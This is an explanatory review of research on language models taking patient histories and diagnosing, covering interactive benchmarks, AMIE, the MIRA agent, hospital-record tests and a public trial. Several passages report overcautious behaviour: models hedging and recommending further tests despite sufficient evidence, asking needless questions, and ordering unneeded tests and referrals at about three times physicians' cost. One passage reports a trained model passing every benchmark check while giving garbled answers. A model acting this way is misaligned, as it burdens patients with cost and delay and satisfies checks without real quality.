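Ravenda and colleagues gave seven models each case in two forms. In the static form, the model received the patient's script and every test result at once. In the interactive form, it had to obtain the same information itself. In a third experiment, the researchers removed the diagnoses from the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the model that did best in conversation, and asked every other model to diagnose the patients from those transcripts.

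| Model | Given the full case | Interviewing the patient | Given GLM 5.3 Flash's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | (its own) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

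All seven models scored 25 to 37 percentage points lower when they had to interview the patient than when they were given the full case. GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing from a full case but came third when it had to gather the facts. The scores include partly correct diagnoses, such as the right type of disease without the exact subtype. GLM 5.3 Flash got 366 of the 1,000 cases fully right in conversation and another 178 partly right.

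The borrowed interviews helped the three weakest models most. Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy, which means it could interpret many findings that it had failed to ask for. Longer interviews did not reliably bring higher accuracy. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Most models used slightly more turns on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right.

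Ravenda and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from gathering information rather than reasoning about it. That fits the results for the weaker models, which recovered about two-thirds of their loss or slightly more. The conclusion is less certain for GPT-6 Luna, which regained only 9 of its 37 lost points. The researchers attribute this to GLM 5.3 Flash also missing important evidence. Another possibility is that models are worse at using facts scattered through a long conversation than the same facts in a tidy record. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no model received the complete evidence as a conversation.

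The full case may also be unusually easy, because it can include a biopsy or other result that nearly establishes the diagnosis. The journal tends to publish complicated or uncommon cases, and no doctors took the test. Several of the models are small or fast versions rather than their makers' strongest. The difference of 25 to 37 points therefore measures how much these models depend on someone else having worked up the case, but not how they compare with a physician.

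### Resident physicians on the same patients

Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, did include doctors. They turned 1,387 cases, most of them from exam questions and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, into structured records and had 15 models diagnose each case, first from the record and then by questioning a simulated patient. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower with the simulated patient. Removing the answer options had already lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points. Comparing a multiple-choice score directly with a consultation score would therefore overstate the effect of the conversation, because part of the drop comes from the missing options.

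Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient in 60 of the difficult cases, with the same limit of 20 turns. They diagnosed 27, 29 and 31 of the cases correctly, an average of 48%. Five models averaged 27%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 19 right. The doctors also needed fewer turns, about 7 on average, compared with 12 for the models.

This is good evidence that doctors did better than those five models in this kind of interview. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models adapted to medicine. Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, did best over the full set of cases, at 42% compared with 32% for GPT-4o, but the researchers did not compare it with the residents. The doctors also got more than half of their own cases wrong, so a low score in an interactive test does not by itself mean that a model is worse than a doctor.

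Mohamed and colleagues also examined 943 failed consultations by three of the older models. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or gave general advice about further tests, even though it had enough evidence for a diagnosis.

Diagnostic accuracy also depended on how the patient talked. The researchers kept the medical facts fixed and varied the patient's education, fluency and manner. Accuracy differed by about 7 or 8 points between the least and the most educated versions of the patient. In one heart failure case, the model turned towards stomach complaints when the patient talked about eating too much salt. When another version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked whether lying flat made the breathlessness worse. That is a classic sign of heart failure, and a good interviewer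 would ask both versions about it.

### KlinikeBench and strict success

A correct diagnosis can also follow a poor consultation. A model might guess arteritis from the patient's age and the site of the headache, never ask about her eyesight, and order no blood test. Most interactive tests would give it full marks. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to score the whole encounter in *KlinikeBench*.

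Thirty-five clinicians from Canada and China wrote the 333 tasks, which cover 304 diagnoses. For each task, they specified the patient's story and manner, the topics the doctor must ask about, and the tools the doctor must use. The tools are commands for actions such as looking up vital signs, ordering a scan, prescribing a drug or referring the patient. A typical task has four required topics and five required tools. The model has 32 turns in total, including tool use, and can use at most ten of them to talk to the patient.

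The scoring rule for task *i* is:

sᵢ = Dᵢ × Wᵢ × Aᵢ × 1[Hᵢ = 1]

Dᵢ is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is not. Wᵢ is 1 if the model used every required tool. Aᵢ is 1 if it met the task's constraints on those actions. Hᵢ is the share of must-ask topics that the model raised, and the last term is 1 only when that share is 100%. A topic doesn't count if the patient mentioned it without the model asking. The terms are multiplied, so a single omission reduces the task's score to zero. The overall result, called strict success, is the share of tasks with a score of 1.

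Fang and colleagues tested 31 models in September 2026. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required tools used | Must-ask topics raised | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
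| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 5 diagnosed nine patients in ten correctly and raised nine in ten of the required topics, but it met the clinicians' full specification in fewer than three encounters in ten. Failure to use the required tools accounts for much of the gap. The model used all of them in only 44% of encounters, so it could not have scored higher than that even if it had asked every question and made every diagnosis correctly. Across the 31 models, diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.6%, and the share of encounters that met the full specification averaged 13.4%.

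#### Conversation against the intake summary

Some models diagnosed better in conversation than from a written summary, while others did worse. Fang and colleagues gave several models a summary of each patient's complaint, history, medications, allergies and family history, and asked for an immediate diagnosis. GPT-5.4 was right about 67% of the time from the summary and 80% of the time when it conducted the encounter. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy fell from 64% with the summary to 29% in the encounter, and the smaller DeepSeek-v4-flash's fell from 64% to 18%.

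GPT-5.4's gain is consistent with the losses that Ravenda and colleagues found. Their static version contained every test result, so a conversation could not provide more information. The intake summary in KlinikeBench contained the history but not a full set of test results, so a model could learn more by asking questions and ordering studies.

Poor questioning is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-v4-pro's sharp drop in score, since the model raised 88% of the must-ask topics, almost as many as Claude Opus 5. A related model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, came second of seven at interviewing patients in Hx2Dx. DeepSeek-v4-pro may have had trouble operating the software, which required typed commands, or settling on a final diagnosis. Difficulty with the testing software, as well as with the patient, can lower an interactive score.

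#### Whether the strict standard is fair

Small lapses sharply lower the strict success rate, as they did with whole-case scoring of the exam questions. A typical task has about ten requirements. If errors were independent, a candidate who met each requirement 88% of the time would complete only 28% of tasks (0.88¹⁰). The top score of 29.4% is therefore compatible with meeting most of the requirements. Students, by contrast, can pass an OSCE without earning every mark on the checklist.

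Some failures may have nothing to do with medicine. The scorer looks for the exact name of each required tool, so a model that runs an equivalent command under another name can get no credit. The scorer also doesn't check whether the tool returned anything useful, and often it doesn't. Some laboratory requests come back as unavailable or with a made-up placeholder result, and the system replaces missing vital signs with fixed default values. A sensible doctor might stop ordering tests after repeated results like these, and would then fail the task.

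The limit on steps also affected at least one model. On a sample of 50 tasks, Grok-4.7's strict success rose from 22% to 50% when the researchers raised its limit to 45 steps, although its diagnostic accuracy did not change. Strict success then fell to 38% with 60 steps and 30% with no limit. This odd pattern suggests that the result of a single run depends a good deal on chance. The other four models in that experiment changed by 8 percentage points or less.

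Scores also depended on which model played the patient. On a 50-task sample, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 24% of tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the patient model used in the main test, and in 28% to 38% with the other ten patient models. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate ranged from 8% to 24%. The ranking of the tested models stayed roughly the same, so KlinikeBench is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would conduct a proper consultation.

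Most importantly, Fang and colleagues report no scores for clinicians. Clinicians wrote the cases, and 30 of them rated the realism of the conversations, scoring the simulated patients slightly higher than a set of reference dialogues. But nobody reports testing doctors with the same 32 turns and the same hidden checklist. Experienced doctors often disagree about which tests a patient needs, so a good doctor might also complete well under half of the tasks. Until someone measures this, we cannot conclude from the 29.4% figure that the best models fall below a human standard.

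The rule can also be too lenient, because the checklist records whether a topic came up, not whether a patient could follow the consultation. Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the benchmark. In one case, it passed every check that GPT-6 Astra passed, although some of what it told the patient was garbled.

### Stopping too early and advising too early

In a study published in July 2026, Braitsch and colleagues tested when models stop looking for information. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds covering the first clinic visit, the first week in hospital and long-term treatment planning. In each round, a model could request one piece of information per turn before giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall.

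In the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the last round, they obtained 26%, often stopping after only one or two requests. The results they didn't request included genetic findings that determine which treatment a patient should receive. Models that obtained more of the information also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69.

The correlation doesn't prove that asking for more information would make a given model more accurate, because stronger models may both ask better questions and know more medicine. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is not a lack of medical knowledge, but their analysis of the last round leaves room for doubt. Between the first and last rounds, the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 49% to 42%, and the share of completely wrong ones fell from 17% to 12%. The models usually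 identified the right disease but failed to give its exact subtype and risk category. A model could miss these details because it never requested the genetic result or because it didn't know the classification. The study doesn't report how haematologists performed on the same cases.

Models can also ask too many questions. Yang and Wu showed three models 50 artificial patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed. Each model had to give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician, without knowing how much evidence was missing. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had 75% of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half of the cases when it had all the evidence. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations.

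When Qwen did ask, Yang and Wu compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random. Qwen was willing to give a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the fact it had chosen and 57% of the time after a random one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The chosen facts did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. In terms of the earlier calculation, Qwen's questions made it more confident but did not necessarily have a high likelihood ratio.

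#### What assistants do with the first message

The first reply matters a lot for a member of the public at home. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran their four invented cases, including the patient with vomiting and a skipped insulin injection, on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They ran each case once per model. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also contained questions, but they came with or after the advice, and a sick person may not read that far.

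In the vomiting case, all three models began with home care advice for food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. The exception among the four cases was a patient who opened with chest pain. All three models replied to that patient with emergency warning signs and questions. This matches Handler and colleagues' finding that, in ordinary health conversations, models responded better to signs of danger than to missing information.

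Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. The number of first replies that opened with home care fell from 9 to 0, which suggests that the habit depends partly on how developers set up their assistants.

The instruction did not make the models choose better questions. In a separate set of runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked. Before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin in a planned remark, the diabetes had come out in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In another case, about a sore calf, all six conversations brought out the patient's long car journey, which pointed to a possible blood clot. Once the models learned the key facts, they all recognised the danger and gave more urgent advice.

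These results come from only four cases, with no doctors for comparison, so they can't be used to estimate how often assistants miss something serious. A nurse on a telephone line might also give some advice before asking about insulin. The results do provide a small example of a model failing to ask the question that would reveal diabetic ketoacidosis, even though it has learned what the condition looks like.

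#### Training a model to take a history

Developers can train models to question patients better. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (*Note2Chat*, 2026) turned hospital notes on 4,972 patients into invented conversations between doctor and patient, and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on most of them. They then had it practise on simulated patients and rewarded conversations that uncovered more of the findings in the original note, reached the right diagnosis and stayed short. The trained model put the correct diagnosis first 21 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, a much larger model.

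The comparison favours the trained model, whose training notes came from the same source as the test and covered the same ten conditions, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Still, Fang and colleagues saw a similar effect in KlinikeBench, where Qwen3-4B asked about 78% of the must-ask topics in new cases after training on successful encounters by stronger models, up from 40% before. Poor history-taking in general-purpose models may therefore be due in large part to training on medical examples that mostly come with the facts already collected.

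### AMIE and consultations with actors

Google trained AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) specifically for medical conversation. It learned from real consultations and medical questions, and practised on a simulated patient while another model criticised it. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in a study modelled on an OSCE. Trained actors played the patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Each actor had one consultation with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and by text chat, without knowing which was which.

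Specialist physicians judged AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE's advantage held when only the first diagnosis on each list counted, so its longer lists do not explain the difference. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26, including measures of communication and empathy.

Tu and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the exchange of interviews in Hx2Dx, in which they gave AMIE the doctors' conversations and asked it for a diagnosis. AMIE was about as accurate with these as with its own conversations, and more accurate than the doctors in both cases. It was therefore about equal to the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it. By contrast, GPT-6 Luna did better with another model's interviews than with its own. In separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's accuracy fell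 when the patient had low English literacy.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) extended the design to chats in which patients could upload images. The largest test so far, in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), compared a new version of AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios, each with three visits. Between visits, symptoms changed, test results arrived and treatments worked or failed. Both AMIE and the doctors could consult a collection of clinical guidelines, and three specialists rated every plan.

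| Share of plans rated favourably | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate, visit 1 | 95% | 72% |
| Overall plan appropriate, visit 2 | 96% | 80% |
| Overall plan appropriate, visit 3 | 98% | 81% |
| Treatment precise enough, visit 1 | 96% | 62% |
| Treatment precise enough, visit 2 | 95% | 65% |
| Treatment precise enough, visit 3 | 95% | 67% |

AMIE did at least as well as the doctors on all 15 measures of plan quality, except for a few small differences that were not statistically significant. For example, the doctors scored 90% for avoiding unnecessary tests at the third visit, against 88% for AMIE. When specialists and actors compared the two on broader skills, about half of the comparisons were ties, and AMIE won most of the rest.

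The design suited AMIE in some ways. The scenarios followed published guidelines, and plans scored higher on several measures if they matched or cited them. AMIE can search long guidelines in seconds and write every dose and follow-up date, while a doctor typing in a chat window is likely to be briefer. Some of the gap in precision may reflect this extra writing more than better judgement. Doctors also rarely run whole consultations by text, and Tu and colleagues warned that their study did not represent normal practice, even for remote consultations.

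Outside experts raised further points in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre said that close adherence to guidelines may or may not help in real care, where patients often need a more flexible approach. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that general-purpose models with no special clinical training scored about as well as AMIE on one of the study's benchmarks, and suggested that AMIE's advantage may come from general progress in language models. That benchmark is presumably RxQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medicines that Liévin and colleagues also gave to GPT-5 and other models. If so, the result is weak evidence that those models could conduct the consultations as well.

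Differences in training and testing help explain why AMIE did well while the models in Hx2Dx and KlinikeBench scored poorly. AMIE had practised history-taking, and it spoke to human actors portraying less unusual illnesses than those in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It was also compared with doctors, whose first-visit plans the specialists considered appropriate only 72% of the time. KlinikeBench and Hx2Dx compare models with an ideal answer, not with doctors. Residents did outperform the models in MedRoundsQA, but those models were older and lacked AMIE's preparation.

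Google has since tested AMIE with real patients in a clinic, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). But it has not released the system, which Valencia argued makes independent evaluation impossible. Outside researchers therefore cannot run AMIE on KlinikeBench or Hx2Dx to see how well it would perform with terse patients, rare diseases and a checklist that Google did not write.

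## Tests on real patient records

AMIE's patients were actors, and most of the other simulated patients came from exam questions or journal articles. Hospital records provide cases that were not written as tests. In 2024, language models diagnosed patients from such records much less accurately than doctors did. By 2026, newer models matched or beat doctors on records from the same hospital, though in ordinary visits models recommended far more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did.

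### How a file differs from a vignette

An emergency doctor's note on the woman with the headache might read:

> 74F, HA x3wk R side, ?glasses. Blurry vision x1, resolved. HTN, needs amlodipine refill. Neuro intact. CT head neg. Labs pending.

The patient's note doesn't mention jaw pain, a possible sign of arteritis, and a reader can't tell whether the doctor asked about it. The note uses abbreviations specific to one hospital. The record also includes an irrelevant prescription refill and a normal scan that doesn't show whether she has arteritis. The file won't contain a confirmed diagnosis until the biopsy result arrives days later.

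Before researchers can use a patient's record as a test, they have to remove the answer, which appears in the discharge summary and often in the radiologist's conclusions. They can't recover information that nobody entered, such as a paper X-ray report that came with a transferred patient. Records also vary in how much they contain. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (2026), a study of myeloma, a blood cancer, patients at a specialist centre had a median of 50.5 documents, compared with 29 in a public database.

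The answer key is usually the diagnosis the hospital recorded at discharge, so a misdiagnosis that nobody corrected would count as the right answer, as in Hampton's 1975 study.

### Abdominal emergencies in 2024

The public database in the myeloma study was MIMIC-IV, which holds anonymised records of almost 300,000 patients seen at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. For *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues selected 2,400 patients from it who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The researchers blanked out the name of the disease wherever it appeared and cut each radiology report down to its findings.

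They tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and four models derived from it. The database's rules barred them from sending records to OpenAI or Google, so they could not test GPT-4.

Four hospital doctors and the five models first diagnosed 80 of the patients, given all the information. The German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points below the doctors. Three of the models then diagnosed the full set of patients twice, once with all the information supplied and once starting with only the history, when they had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans themselves.

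| Model | All information supplied | Model requests the information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

The models lost some diagnostic accuracy because they did not request relevant exams and tests. WizardLM asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases. Among patients with pancreatitis, OASST asked for pancreatic enzymes, a key blood test for the disease, in 57% of cases and made the correct diagnosis in only 44%.

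The models also had trouble interpreting the information they were given. Given a blood result and its normal range, WizardLM recognised only 24% of the high values as high, and even OASST, the best of the three, recognised only 77%. Extra information often lowered accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher when it was given only the history and blood tests than when it was given the whole file. Changing the order in which the examination, blood tests and scans were presented changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. The best order differed by disease, so a doctor would have needed to guess the diagnosis before choosing the order.

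This weakness doesn't show up in exam questions, which present each case as a tidy vignette. Hager and colleagues concluded that the models were not fit to make clinical decisions on their own. This was fair for the Llama 2 generation, but later tests at the same hospital gave very different results.

### Second opinions in the emergency department

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024. The title of their 2024 preprint began with "Superhuman", but the version published in *Science* in April 2026 dropped the word. Most of the experiments used written cases, but one used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, with the text taken directly from the files.

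The researchers stopped each case at three points: triage on arrival, the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two senior internal medicine physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and usually said they couldn't tell whether the author was a person or a model. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

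| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, the first physician about 42, and the second about 38. By admission, o1's lead over the first physician had shrunk to two patients, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant.

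Rao and colleagues found that models do worst at the open-ended start of a case. Here too, o1 was least accurate at triage, at 67%, but so were the physicians, and they trailed o1 by more at triage than at admission. Without the physicians' scores, o1's triage result would have looked like a failing of the model.

The comparison included only two physicians, who read the files outside their usual setting. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. A correct diagnosis counted wherever it appeared in the list, so giant cell arteritis in fourth place would get credit, even though the woman with the headache needs to start steroids that day.

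Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency staff mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, which may not require the final diagnosis. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey made a similar objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. According to the press release, the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", but the model only offered second opinions on the diagnosis.

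### MIRA, an agent inside the record system

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), a language model that orders tests itself, whereas a model giving a second opinion can rely on tests somebody else ordered. MIRA is an agent, meaning that it acts through software, and it works inside a sealed copy of an electronic record system. It chats with a simulated patient, whose answers come from the history in a real patient's record. It can then request an examination, choose among 246 blood measurements, order scans, prescribe drugs, schedule surgery and admit the patient.

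The researchers took the cases from MIMIC-IV and adapted Hager's method of preparing them. They kept the four abdominal diseases and added pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and pancreatic cancer. Two groups of doctors worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same software.

| | Correct diagnoses in 311 cases |
|---|---|
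| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% |
| Two board-certified physicians and four residents | 71.1% |

Across all 574 cases, MIRA scored 88.9%. It missed only 2 of 148 patients with appendicitis, but its accuracy was 72% for pneumonia and 78% for urinary tract infections, which the doctors also found harder.

The software may have put the doctors at a disadvantage because it made users select each blood measurement separately, which is more tedious for a person than for a program. In a hospital, a doctor can order a standard panel of blood tests with one request. The board-certified physicians requested 28% of the blood measurements in the original files, while MIRA requested 51%. MIRA's lead was largest in pancreatitis, where a blood test is central to the diagnosis, at 95% against 79%. The doctors requested slightly more scans than MIRA.

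The choice of cases also made the task easier. Ferber and colleagues kept a patient only if the emergency department's admission diagnosis matched the main diagnosis at discharge. They wanted cases that a doctor could solve with the first day's results, but the rule also removed patients whom the emergency department had initially misdiagnosed, who would benefit most from a second opinion. They also left out files with no examination, blood tests or necessary scans. Two physicians then reviewed 600 of the remaining cases and excluded 26 because decisive information was missing.

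In a separate experiment, a modified version of MIRA decided whether 80 patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism should be admitted. It admitted all 38 who needed admission and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. A physician who checked its prescriptions for 56 patients found no dangerous drug interactions or allergy conflicts, but about 3% of the prescriptions listed the wrong route of administration, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

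### Why the good and poor results are compatible

Hager's models and MIRA were tested on similar files from the same hospital, and both had to request the evidence, but the best of Hager's models identified 82% of appendicitis cases and MIRA identified 99%. Much of the improvement probably comes from better models, since MIRA used OpenAI's o1 series to plan its steps. Some may come from the software, since MIRA's system blocked invalid requests, while Hager's models tried to use a nonexistent tool once every two to five patients. Neither study shows how much each contributed. MIRA's models were out of date by the time its results appeared, as The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* pointed out, so its score may understate what current models can do.

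Privacy rules kept both Hager's group and the 2026 myeloma team from sending patient records to the leading commercial systems, so they tested open models that could run on local machines. Even a recent study of hospital files may therefore be a poor guide to the strongest models available.

The tests also differ in their cases and scoring. MIRA had to recognise typical cases of eight well-known diseases, while the cases in Hx2Dx were more unusual. MIRA requested only about half of the procedures the hospital had recorded, and the board-certified physicians requested 38%, so both might score poorly under KlinikeBench's all-or-nothing rule.

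Doing well at diagnosis doesn't guarantee doing well at triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* reports how seven models from 2025 rated the urgency of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level as the emergency physician for 61.7% of patients. The models had only the records and, unlike the physician, had not seen the patients. The figure measures agreement with one physician's judgement, and another physician would also have disagreed with some of those ratings.

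### The cost of what models recommend

Many outpatients need no tests. A study in *NEJM AI*, led by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, compared 24 AI systems with the physicians who handled 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), each system read the patient's presenting information and wrote a plan, and the researchers priced the tests and referrals in the system's and the physician's plans at 2026 Medicare rates.

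The physicians' plans cost an average of $97 per visit. Plans from the 20 general-purpose models cost an average of $314, or 3.2 times as much, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). The averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599, so even the lowest was more than twice the physicians' average. Tests accounted for $105 of the $217 difference, and specialist referrals for most of the rest. Plans from systems built for medicine cost no less than those from the general-purpose models.

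The physicians had ordered no tests in 133 of the 200 visits. Depending on the model, the AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often routine ones such as blood counts or cholesterol and thyroid tests. Telling the models to keep costs down narrowed but did not close the gap. In 2024, Healio's *Overly cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* had already reported that ChatGPT was more likely than emergency physicians to recommend unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics.

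Some of the extra care was justified, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something that guidelines supported and the physician had left out. A physician may also skip a blood test because the patient had the same one last month, but not write that down. A model that orders the test has then made a reasonable choice from an incomplete note. The price difference shows how spending would change if clinics followed the models' plans, but it doesn't show which patients would have been better off.

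MIRA ordered only about half of the blood measurements in the hospital's files, but the study can't show whether a model would order tests for someone who needs none. The researchers excluded patients without blood tests or the necessary scans, so everyone in the study had already had a substantial work-up.

### What the file leaves out

By the time a file exists, a clinician has questioned the patient and decided which answers to write down. MIRA's simulated patient can only repeat that history, which the researchers took from the discharge summary, completed after the hospital reached a diagnosis. If the doctor never asked the woman with the headache about chewing, MIRA could not find out about her jaw pain by asking. The doctor would be most likely to ask about it and record it if they already suspected arteritis, so a model that reads about the jaw in her file may be benefiting from that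 suspicion. The file also leaves out much of what the doctor could see and hear, such as how distressed she was.

The available results also reflect the original doctors' choices. When a model in Hager and colleagues' test requested something the hospital had not done for that patient, the researchers had to refuse, so the test could not show whether the request would have helped or harmed the patient.

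The model's recommendations can't change what happened to the patient, so researchers can't find out whether she would have taken the steroids or kept her sight under its plan. They can compare its plan with the hospital's or ask experts to rate it, but expert ratings are an uncertain substitute for knowing what would have happened. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers in Nigeria who revised their plans with a model's help. Academic reviewers preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement.

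## A randomized experiment with members of the public

At home, the woman with the headache would have no clinician to draw out her history. She would have to decide what to tell a chatbot, then use its reply to choose whether to wait for an eye test or go to hospital that day. For several years, researchers hardly tested how well people do this. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews 19 studies of self-triage (judging how urgently one needs care). Four of the studies tested language models, but none of those four let patients enter their own symptoms.

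*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. When the researchers gave medical cases directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition almost every time. People who consulted the same models named one only about a third of the time, less often than people who looked things up in their usual way.

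### How the experiment worked

Three doctors prepared ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The illnesses ranged from a cold, hay fever and tinnitus to pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario addressed the participant as "you" and mixed the symptoms with details about daily life and medical history, some irrelevant. In the haemorrhage scenario, the participant is a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends.

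Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They assigned each person at random to one of four groups, and made each group resemble the UK's adult population. Three groups each chatted with a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group, or about 60 per scenario.

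Participants answered two questions about each scenario. For the first, they chose which service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. Their answer was correct only if it matched the one the three doctors had agreed on.

For the second question, participants had to explain their choice and name every condition they considered relevant. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed possible diagnoses for each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the key, even if its other guesses were wrong. Software matched responses to the key, allowing for misspellings. In a sample of 200 answers that the researchers also scored by hand, the software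 wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

Bean and colleagues published their plan for the human experiment in advance. They later added a test of the models alone, in which each model read the full scenarios and answered the same two questions 600 times.

### Naming the condition and choosing the care

In the experiment, participants who used models did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and about as well at choosing a disposition.

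In the control group, 47% of responses named a relevant condition, compared with at most 34.5% in the three groups that used models, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Bean and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.76 between the control group and the three model groups combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a combined rate of about 33% or 34% for the model groups. The control group was also more likely to name a "red flag" condition, one the doctors had marked as too dangerous to miss.

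| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant response (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the correct disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

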